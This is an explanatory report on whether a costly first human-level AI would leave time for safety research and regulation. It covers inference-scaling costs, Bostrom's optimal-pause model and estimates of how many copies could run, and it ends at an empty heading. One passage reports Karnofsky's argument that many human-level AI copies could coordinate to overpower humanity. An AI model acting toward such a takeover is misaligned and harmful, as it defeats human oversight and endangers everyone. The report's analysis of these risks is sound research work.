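# Whether an expensive first human-level AI would give time for safety research and regulation

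## What it means for human-level AI to exist but be too expensive to use widely

Human-level AI is AI that can do most mental work about as well as a skilled person. A system that matched a good engineer or analyst would meet this definition even if each hour of its work cost thousands of dollars. Such a system could exist for months or years while very few people could afford to use it. Some researchers think this period would give scientists time to study the system, and governments time to regulate it, before it reached the wider economy. Others doubt that the period would happen, or that anyone would use it well. Much of the disagreement is about how AI companies use their computing power.

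### Training and inference

A company builds a modern AI model by *training* it, which means using chips to process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, says that the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays that cost once. Running the trained model is called *inference*. Each request takes chip time and electricity, so the millionth request costs about as much as the first.

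Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Companies that sell access to models generally charge by the token. Many recent models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Their output tokens include these steps, which are not part of the answer text.

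The philosopher Toby Ord set the one-off bill against the running bill in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Measured in computing alone, and leaving out constant factors, his formula for a model's lifetime total is:

*C* ≈ *ND* + *P* + *dNI*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *P* the computing used for any training after the first stage (pre-training), *d* the number of times people use the model, and *I* the number of tokens it produces each time. For a model of about the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Ord takes *N* as a trillion, *D* as ten trillion and *I* as a thousand. With those figures, the total computing spent on use overtakes the computing spent on pre-training after ten billion answers. If each answer grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, this happens after only 100 million answers,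 because each answer takes a hundred times as much computing while pre-training takes the same amount as before.

### The same question at two prices

*Inference scaling* means getting better results by using more computing on each task when the model is used. This affects the cost of each task. For example, OpenAI lists its most capable model on its *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with an effort setting that runs from "low" to "max".

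Suppose an engineer sends the model a 500-token question about a fault in a program. Processing the question costs half a cent. If the model answers in 1,000 tokens, about 750 words, the answer costs five cents. If the engineer raises the effort setting and the same model produces 100,000 tokens for the same question, the answer costs five dollars. That is about the length of a 75,000-word novel, and nearly all of it is intermediate reasoning. A firm with a thousand such questions a day would pay about $50 a day in the first case and $5,000 a day in the second.

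A high price per token does not always mean a high price per task. OpenAI sells another model, GPT-6 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's rates, so 100,000 output tokens from Sol cost one dollar. But if Sol needed more than five times as many tokens to finish a job, Astra would be cheaper. OpenAI advertises Astra partly as being trained to complete tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. List prices are also an imperfect measure of the developer's own costs, since they may be set at a profit or a loss.

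In a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, extra tokens improved AI models' scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic use far more tokens than testers usually allow and submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from one million to ten million tokens per attempt raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to five million raised it by about the same amount. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, going from 16,000 tokens to ten million added only a third of a point. The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample held only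 12 problems, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. The contrast with HealthBench is harder to dismiss, although using the tokens differently might have helped there too.

At Astra's list prices, ten million tokens would cost from about $10, if nearly all of them were stored text that the model was rereading, to $500, if the model had newly written them all. Spending more can add a good deal of ability in some kinds of work and almost none in others. A first human-level system might be very expensive because its developer could reach human level by having the model work at enormous length on each task, long before anyone could get the same quality from a short answer.

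### Copies, hourly cost and cost parity

A *copy* is a running AI system that does about as much work as one person in the same time, so a fast model that does five people's work in parallel counts as five copies. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how many chips are available and how many each copy needs. If every task needs a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can run one-hundredth as many copies, which is why estimates for a new model range from a handful to the "millions" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested.

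*Hourly cost* is what an AI system costs to do work that would take a skilled person one hour, however long the system itself takes. For example, if a model spends four minutes and $5 of tokens on a job that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $2.50.

The measure is used with the *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, records how long skilled people take to complete them, and finds the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) combines the two measures by dividing the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon.

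Ord's figures for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, show how one model's hourly cost can vary with the length of the task. o3 cost about $40 an hour at its most economical, on short tasks, and about $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. Ord warned that METR had only estimated the prices behind OpenAI's curves and that the true costs might be several times lower, so the figures illustrate the idea but don't settle whether AI costs more than people. He also noted that a buyer at the 50% horizon is paying for an agent that fails half the time. If each attempt costs $5 and half of them fail, a success costs $10 on average, not counting the work of finding out which attempts failed.

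*Cost parity* is the point at which the AI's hourly cost equals the wage of a person who could do the same work. It would arrive at different times for different jobs, partly because wages differ. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, a system would cost less than a lawyer on $300 an hour but more than a bookkeeper on $30. The system's hourly cost would also vary, because some jobs need far more tokens than others. AI ability is uneven too, or "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systems up to the end of 2025 had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while simple errors could still derail their work on multi-step projects. The term "human-level" hides these differences. Ord, writing for Forethought, kept the term but suggested also asking, more exactly, whether a system costs more or less than the wage for a particular job when it first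 does that job better than people.

### Three reasons why a system might run in small numbers

The simplest reason a human-level AI system would stay rare is that it costs more than the people it would replace. A company that can hire an analyst for $80 an hour has little use for an equally good system at $800 an hour. Some uses would still justify the price, such as work that cannot wait for a person to become free, but they would not make the system widespread.

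A shortage of chips could also keep human-level AI from being widely used, even if the system costs less than a person. A small example came in June 2026, when Anthropic released a new, more powerful class of model. The company included it in standard subscriptions for about two weeks, after which, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Nine Things About Claude Mythos 5 That Matter*, customers would have to pay by use until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it. Such scarcity tends to raise the price, because buyers bid against each other for the available copies, though each copy may cost little to run. Chip shortages and high running costs still have a common cause, since a copy that ties up many chips is both expensive to run and hard to replicate.

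The developer may also refuse to sell. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of that same class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had at first judged the model too dangerous to release. A public version, Claude Fable 5, followed in June. Anthropic explained that its safeguards pass questions on some topics to a less capable model. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still gives misuse as its reason for caution, citing the risk that people could use such models for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

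High running costs and scarce chips are the only causes of limited access that follow from the system's expense. A developer can also hold back a model that costs pennies to run, but it can reverse that decision overnight, whereas nobody can make an expensive model cheap just by deciding to. Outsiders can easily confuse these causes, and more than one may apply to the same company at the same time. Anthropic limited access in April over safety and in June over capacity. The difference matters even if none of these models counts as human-level. If a human-level system is rare because its developer is being careful, its rarity is not evidence that expense gives time for safety research and regulation.

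### When the window opens and closes

The *window* is the period in which human-level AI exists but is too expensive to use widely. It starts when a developer first has a system that can do most mental work about as well as a skilled person, if that system costs too much or needs too many chips to run widely. If the first such system is cheap and enough chips already exist, there is no window.

The gap between human-level AI existing and being widely used closes once its hourly cost is below the wage in most jobs and there are enough chips to run it in large numbers. Both conditions are necessary. If the system costs $1,000 an hour, spare chips will go unused, and if it costs $1 an hour but only a few hundred customers can get it, it will have little effect on the economy. The lower cost may come from a different model that replaces the original, perhaps one made by *distillation*, which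 means training a cheaper model to reproduce the outputs of a more expensive one.

The period when human-level AI exists but is too expensive to use widely would have no clear start or end. People will argue about when a system became human-level, because AI is better at some tasks than others, and outsiders might not notice the start if the developer kept the system to itself. The end would vary by occupation, because wages and the number of tokens needed to do the work differ. AI would become cheaper than lawyers, for example, before it became cheaper than bookkeepers.

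Steve Newman's 2023 newsletter post *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly what this report calls human-level AI. Newman expected AGI to have no single moment of arrival, unlike nuclear weapons, which went from theory to fact at a known minute in July 1945 with the first test explosion. He therefore asked forecasters to say whether they meant the date when a single system barely works in a laboratory and fills a data centre, or the date when a business can order a thousand affordable workers. He noted that most people earn between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars an hour. He wrote that a human-level system at $1,000 an hour would be a "laboratory curiosity", while the same system at $1 an hour would be "profoundly transformative".

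The gap between Newman's two dates depends on how fast the price falls. He assumed that computing per dollar improves by about 27% a year and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every nine months. Over two years, chips would improve by a factor of about 1.6 and algorithms by about 6.3, which together would cut the price tenfold. At that rate, the fall from $1,000 to $1 would take six years. He thought it could take longer, because the starting price might be higher than $1,000. It could also take less time. His rates date from 2023, and a tenfold fall every year would cut the gap to three years.

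Price is only one of the obstacles Newman thought AGI would face. A cheap system may still be too unreliable for a hospital, face regulatory barriers, or be slow to spread in an industry that still used faxes in 2023. These obstacles delay wide use, but the delays aren't part of the window because cheaper computing would not end them. Some dangers also don't require wide use. A few expert-level copies in one laboratory might be enough to help design a biological weapon, in Newman's example, while an upheaval of the whole economy would take many millions.

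People who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether a high initial cost would give time for safety research and regulation. Ord thinks that if the first human-level systems cost more than human labour, researchers could study them, and leaders could see them at work, before they transformed society. Others argue that the chips used to train such a system will be able to run very many copies of it from the first day. Some accept that it may start out expensive but expect the price to drop too fast for careful research or new laws. Still others grant that there would be time but think developers would use it to cut costs, while chips and demand built up before the system became affordable.

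## The case that a costly first system gives time to study and regulate it

Toby Ord's argument starts from a change in how developers improve their models. For years they mainly scaled up pre-training. By late 2024, unnamed employees at leading companies were telling reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because good training data was running out. Shortly before that, OpenAI had announced o1, a reasoning model whose scores on a hard mathematics test rose when it used more computing on each problem. In his essay for Forethought in February 2025, Ord asked what would follow if most further progress came from this kind of inference scaling. Eight months later Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, revised the argument for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. The steps are the same in both versions:

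1. New abilities come mainly from using more computing on each task, while pre-training stands still or advances slowly.
2. Each tenfold rise in that computing may make the model up to ten times as expensive to run.
3. The first human-level systems may therefore cost more than the people who could do the same work.
4. While they do, researchers can study these systems, and leaders can see them at work, before they transform society.

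The argument holds only while developers use the extra computing to answer users. If they use it to train better models instead, running costs need not rise, and Ord expects governments and the public to get less warning.

Ord gives the last step a single sentence in each version. He explains more clearly why demonstrations matter when discussing the opposite case, in which companies keep their best models to themselves. Politicians and the public then can't try the models, so the range of policies they would accept doesn't shift, and the eventual release comes as a bigger shock. Demonstrating an expensive system might have the reverse effect. For example, a minister who had watched one do a good lawyer's job might support rules that had seemed extreme a month earlier.

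### How much extra computing a gain in ability takes

Ord's February essay has a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of improving a model:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) now uses 10,000 times as much inference on each task. That is an increase of four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and it counts as 2.8 orders of magnitude of additional training compute. The model should then perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷.

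The 0.7 in the formula lies inside a range from earlier research, some of it on board games. In the GovAI version, Ord omits the formula and gives only the range, saying that ten times as much inference can be worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Over four orders of magnitude, the low end is worth about 80 times as much pre-training and the high end 10,000 times. He adds that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, whereas the formula has no limit. Engineers can raise the point where gains level off, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. But he expects the benefit to be greatest on problems with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time. The UK researchers who tested extra tokens on medical advice found almost no improvement. If that is typical of much professional work,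 inference scaling alone may not produce a system that is human-level at most mental work.

### Why the extra computing raises running costs

Ord's formula for a model's lifetime computing, *C* ≈ *ND* + *P* + *dNI*, shows why it matters whether a developer scales up pre-training or inference. The number of parameters, *N*, affects both training and use, while the number of tokens in each answer, *I*, affects only use. To scale up pre-training tenfold, developers normally increase the parameters and the training data by about 3.2 times each, so the larger model costs about 3.2 times as much to run. By the 0.7 rule, getting the same improvement from inference takes about 27 times as many tokens per answer, so each answer costs about 27 times as much.

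For larger gains, the two routes differ widely in cost. Suppose a developer's model costs $1 for each human-hour of work it attempts and is two effective orders of magnitude short of human level. Reaching human level by pre-training would raise the hourly cost to about $10, while reaching it by inference scaling would raise it to about $720. A firm that pays people $100 an hour would switch to the first system but not the second. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the exchange rate between inference and pre-training. With the range in the GovAI version, the second system could cost anywhere from $100 to more than $15,000 an hour.

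Ord says "up to" ten times because a user can spend more on hard tasks without spending more on easy ones. A user might, for example, use a thousand times the usual computing on one mathematics problem. If one task in ten needs a hundred times the usual computing and the rest need no extra, the average cost rises only about elevenfold. So the same system might be much too expensive for original research but cheap for office correspondence.

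The formula also explains how a developer could afford to study a system that was too expensive for almost anyone to use. Inference scaling becomes expensive because of *d*, the number of times people use the model. Ord notes that the answer to a single question could run to trillions of tokens before it made much difference to the total. On his figures for a model of about GPT-4's size, trained on ten trillion tokens, a thousand tests of 100 million tokens each would use about 1% as much computing as pre-training did. A company serving millions of customers at that length would need far more computing than it used to train the model. This is the strongest part of Ord's case, because a laboratory could run its tests at little extra expense even if ordinary offices couldn't afford the system.

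### Slower growth after the first system

In a footnote to the GovAI version, Ord suggests that a system which reached human level through inference scaling might also be slower than a person. Amodei's estimate of millions of copies assumed that each would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A hundredfold slowdown would take a system from 50 times human speed to half human speed. The total work done in a day falls by the same factor whether the developer has fewer copies or slower ones.

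High running costs would also delay a feedback loop. If a human-level system costs $10 an hour and replaces work worth $100, its developer can make up to $90 on each hour, rent more chips with the money, run more copies and earn more. Ord expected a cheap first system to start this loop immediately. At $720 an hour, the system loses money on ordinary work, so the loop can't start until the cost falls. The delay applies only to growth funded by the system's earnings, since a developer can still buy chips with investors' money.

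### Stolen and published models

A model's parameters, also called its *weights*, fit in a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. This is why AI companies guard their weights, and why people argue about open-weight models, whose developers publish the file.

Ord argues that inference scaling makes a model's weights less valuable to steal. With his GPT-4 figures, a thief who produced ten billion answers of 1,000 tokens each would save half the total computing by stealing the weights. If each answer took 100,000 tokens, the thief would save about 1%. Ord added in the February essay that the saving would also shrink over time if training stayed at the GPT-4 level, because the cost of training such a model from scratch would keep falling about fourfold a year.

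Publishing the weights of an expensive human-level model would not put it into wide use, because anyone who downloaded it would still have to pay for every hour it worked. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become less useful to their users and less worrying as a way for dangerous abilities to spread. The same running costs would keep a theft or leak from immediately ending the time for study and regulation.

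In the GovAI version, Ord makes an exception and softens the claim from "reducing" the value of securing weights to "somewhat reducing" it. Running costs hardly hinder a thief who needs only a few tasks done, such as, in his example, someone seeking information needed to get chemical or biological weapons. At the illustrative $720 an hour, a hundred hours of expert-level work would cost $72,000, which would probably not deter a group capable of stealing the weights. Inference scaling makes this danger worse in one respect, because a weaker model can reach the necessary level if someone spends enough on each question.

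As Newman pointed out, some dangers need only a few copies of the system. This exception limits the whole case, not just the part about theft. Inference scaling may also make some rules harder to enforce. Ord expects monitoring of large sites and controls on chip exports to work less well because companies can spread inference across many data centres.

### Bostrom's case for a chosen pause

Ord describes a delay that cost imposes, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for a pause that developers or governments choose. His working paper covers AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and deliberately draws no exact line between them. His model leaves out the cost of running the system, but the paper is relevant to Ord's argument because Bostrom tries to work out how much a delay is worth and when it is worth most.

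Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that the average living person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

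The choice becomes harder when waiting makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's model, a person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time *t*, are:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term counts the years a person expects to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ today, 1 in 40, and *m*₁ after the launch, 1 in 1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at rate *r* as safety research advances. Under this formula, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

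The table sets that level beside the best delays in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
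| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 1% of its current level each year. Waiting a year then lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points, while the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year. If the risk instead falls by 99% a year, waiting is well worth it, but a few months are enough to remove most of the risk. Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly, but still fast enough for waiting to help.

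The exact delays depend heavily on the assumptions. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best delay is zero.

### Safety progress once the system exists

The later part of Bostrom's paper comes closest to Ord's argument. There he drops the assumption that safety research advances at a steady pace. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on earlier systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run the real system in a confined setting, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

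In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% a year after that. If a system started with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the risk would fall to about 14% after 0.3 years and about 10.5% after 1.3 years. Five more years at 5% would lower it only to about 8%.

If such a system already existed, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20%, and 6.3 years for 80%. These are the points at which Bostrom's assumed rates drop, so the pauses depend on his guesses about when the easy gains run out, and he has no measurements of that. The estimates deserve less weight than the more general claim that a month of research on the real system is worth more than a month of research before it exists. That claim is plausible, at least for problems that depend on details nobody knows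 in advance.

That claim leads Bostrom to favour reaching AGI quickly and then slowing down before full deployment, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is 20 years away by default and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If the decision-maker could bring AGI forward at will, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then wait 1.3 years.

If Bostrom is right about the windfall in safety progress, Ord's window, created by high running costs, would come at a very useful time, and even four months would matter. Researchers would have the real system to examine. But Bostrom expects some of the progress to come from the system's own work on safety, and a system that runs in only a few copies could not do much of that work.

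Another advantage of a chosen pause is that its length can depend on what researchers find. Bostrom models this with a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Such a test can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and to keep working after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom stresses that tests are only useful if the people in charge let the results change their decision. A pause caused by high running costs could end just after a system had failed its third test, because those costs would fall regardless of the results.

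### Whose lives the model counts

In all of these figures, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, not those of future generations, who would never exist if a launch killed everyone. He notes that in 2003, when he did count future generations, he reached a very different conclusion, that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to the restriction. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another pointed out that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as the world's survival. Bostrom replied to the second reader that he didn't think the restricted view was correct, all things considered, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated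 ethical question. The objection is a good reason to reject his short delays as policy, but it doesn't weaken the case for a window, because anyone who gives weight to future people should be willing to wait longer for a safer launch.

### How pauses go wrong

Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, partly because he thinks a badly run pause could be worse than no pause. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Badly designed rules could burden companies with paperwork without making anything safer. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military programmes exempted on national security grounds. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. And if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended.

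These dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk that it creates bureaucracy or that work moves to the military. An international ban could also stop competitors, but it would need strict enforcement and might become permanent.

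A delay caused by running costs would avoid several of these problems. Nobody would have to design or enforce it, and a competitor that relied on the same amount of inference would face the same costs. It is also unlikely to become a permanent ban. However, it would not protect against an explosive advance afterwards, because the better chips and algorithms that lowered the price and ended the delay could also drive that advance.

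## The case that the first system would run in large numbers from the start

Ord's case depends on the first human-level system running in small numbers. Most people who have tried to estimate the number expect it to be large, because training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. A developer that has spent months training a model on a huge number of chips can then use those chips to run copies of it.

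### Why the training chips could run so many copies

Developers train a model on trillions of tokens, far more than any person processes in a lifetime. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and computing, assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

Ord's formula for lifetime computing turns this gap into a number of copies. Pre-training takes about *ND* units of computing and producing one token takes about *N*, so the computing that trained a model could also produce about *D* tokens. If the developer spreads those tokens over as many days as the training took:

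copies ≈ *D* ÷ (*t* × *w*)

Here *t* is the length of training in days, and *w* is the number of tokens the system needs for one person's day of work. For Ord's model of about GPT-4's size, *D* is ten trillion. If training took 100 days and a day's work needed 240,000 tokens, the chips used for training could run about 420,000 copies. The true figure would be about three times higher, because training takes roughly three times as much computing per token as running does, a constant factor that Ord's formula leaves out.

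The number of parameters, *N*, cancels out because a bigger model needs more compute to run, but its developer also needed more chips to train it. A sceptic therefore needs a reason to think that the first human-level system will use many more tokens than a person would for the same work, not just that it will be enormous. Inference scaling is such a reason, because it raises *w* without changing *D*.

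### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a well-known version of the argument in 2022. He imagined a human-level AI, arriving around 2036, that would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each.

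Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity if they worked together, because there would be so many of them. He estimated that the copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He also expected their number to grow quickly, as they earned money for more chips and found ways to use each chip more efficiently.

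Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, which estimated the computing needed for such a system partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that running the system would take about a tenth of the computing in her central estimate. Using her central figure with the same training run lowers the total to about 30 million copies running for a year. Karnofsky argued that using her central estimates throughout would raise the total, because the system would arrive later and require a larger training run.

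A reader asked Karnofsky what would happen if the developer had spent nearly its whole budget on training. A company that owned its chips could keep using them, but one that had rented them would have to pay again. He replied that a company able to raise money for a speculative project could raise at least as much once the project had worked. That is convincing if each copy earns more than it costs. If each copy costs more than the person it replaces, investors would have to keep covering losses, and money would be harder to raise.

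### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, started from a model that already existed. His estimate of how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run has five steps:

1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days. There are about ten million seconds in 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.
2. A common rule for efficient training calls for about 20 tokens of data per parameter. For a training run of this size, the rule implies about 500 billion parameters.
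3. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 10¹² operations.
4. The training chips could therefore produce about three million tokens per second.
5. If a person's thinking, speaking and writing add up to ten tokens per second, that is the output of 300,000 people.

Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would take a hundred times as much computing, but running the model would take only ten times as much per token, so the training chips could run ten times as many copies. The chips used to train GPT-5 could run three million copies of it, and those used to train GPT-6 could run 30 million.

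OpenAI didn't follow the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters to produce each token, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4, so each token takes less compute than Davidson expected. But GPT-5 can also reason at length before it answers, and hard tasks now take many more tokens, which is the change Ord describes.

The 300,000 in Davidson's estimate are streams of text, each produced at about human speed. They were not copies of a human-level system, because GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs at any speed. Davidson, one of the main sources of the high estimates, noted in his 2023 report on AI takeoff that developers might first automate every task by using an enormous amount of computing for each AI worker. The AI workforce would then start out smaller than the human one, and Ord would be right.

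### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a higher estimate in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought developers would soon be able to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, which would later work at ten times human speed or more. His estimate is higher partly because he assumes a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. At that rate, the chips that trained GPT-4 could match 1.8 million people instead of 300,000.

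Aschenbrenner also assumes that a token from a more capable model costs no more to produce, because better algorithms make up for the model's greater size. He points out that OpenAI's prices didn't rise between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI gives GPT-5's price as $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Sol still costs about that much, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much. It is therefore doubtful that the price would stay flat for the first model to reach human level, though the assumption is reasonable for a developer's second-best model.

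Amodei's estimate of "millions" assumes the same reuse of training chips, in clusters of the size he expected by about 2027. He also assumed that each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million instances would be equivalent to 10 million to 100 million copies running at human speed.

*Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper's blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly claims that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. A company with 1,000 employees would then have 100 million workers.

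### Five ways to estimate the number

These estimates differ partly because their authors measure human work in different ways. Stewart Hunter and Taylor tried several approaches side by side in 2024, in a four-week project for a course run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. They wanted to know how much human-level AI would change the world if progress then stalled, for example because a government stopped further development or a war cut off the supply of chips. Their basic formula is:

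number of copies = computing available ÷ computing needed per copy

They take the largest feasible training run for a system built in 2030 to be 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Completing it in 100 days requires chips that can perform 2.3 × 10²² operations per second. One of their measures of a person is reading speed, 238 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens per second. The figures below use that measure except where the method compares the system with the brain.

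The first method assumes a fixed ratio between the computing needed to train a model and the computing needed to produce one token. For GPT-3 the ratio was about 900 billion. Under this assumption, computing per token rises in proportion to training computing, so the number of copies stays the same however large the training run is. That number is about 20,000 with GPT-3's ratio and 130,000 with GPT-4's. Stewart Hunter and Taylor find this method the least appealing because they see no reason for the ratio to stay fixed. The ratio would stay fixed only if developers stopped increasing the amount of training data.

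The second method adopts Aschenbrenner's assumption that the cost per token stays constant. Stewart Hunter and Taylor estimate that ChatGPT had about 26 million daily users in 2024, each making 15 requests a day and getting 2,000 tokens per reply, for a total of about nine million tokens per second. They expect a training run by 2030 almost 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, so they allow for almost 10,000 times as many tokens. From this they estimate 16 billion copies, about twice the number of people in the world.

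The third method is based on the computing power needed to match the human brain, rather than on tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough, given the right software. Dividing the available computing power by that figure gives 23 million copies.

The fourth method starts from the output of an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. One H100 could run GPT-4 at about 256 tokens per second, and a 2030 model with 100 times as many parameters at a hundredth of that speed. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that manufacturers could supply about 100 million H100 equivalents for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. The developer could run 49 million copies on 100 million of these chips, with a range of about 10 million to 190 million.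 The estimate of 49 million may be too high, because 100 million chips would support a training run more than four times the size that Stewart Hunter and Taylor assume for 2030. They assume a smaller run because they expect electricity to run short before chips do.

**Quality.** The first four methods all treat a token from the AI as worth as much as a token of human thought. In the fifth, Stewart Hunter and Taylor correct for this by adding a term called *capabilities per token*. If its value is 0.001, the system needs a thousand tokens to achieve what a person would achieve with one. It might use the extra tokens correcting mistakes, for example, or trying approaches that fail.

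Their printed formula has this term the wrong way up. It multiplies the computing needed per copy by the capabilities per token, so a model whose tokens were worth a thousandth as much would run in a thousand times as many copies. A less capable token should reduce the number. The correct form is:

number of copies = computing available × capabilities per token ÷ computing needed per copy

Here, the computing needed per copy is what the system would need if its tokens were as good as a person's. The error seems to be only in the formula, since Stewart Hunter and Taylor write that the adjustment lowers their estimates.

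| Method | Copies in 2030 if AI tokens are as good as a person's | Copies if each token is worth a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, from GPT-3 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Constant cost per token | 16 billion | 16 million |
| Brain | 23 million | 23,000 |
| Chips | 49 million | 49,000 |

Stewart Hunter and Taylor conclude that the first human-level system would probably run in somewhere between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of copies, most likely towards the upper end. Their estimates are hard to narrow further. The average across their first four methods, for every year to 2040, is 2.8 billion, but it falls by a factor of 46, to 61 million, when they remove the ten highest and ten lowest estimates. An average this sensitive to a few extreme values is a poor guide to the likely number, and the choice of method affects the result more than the arithmetic within each method does.

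### What OpenAI could run in 2025

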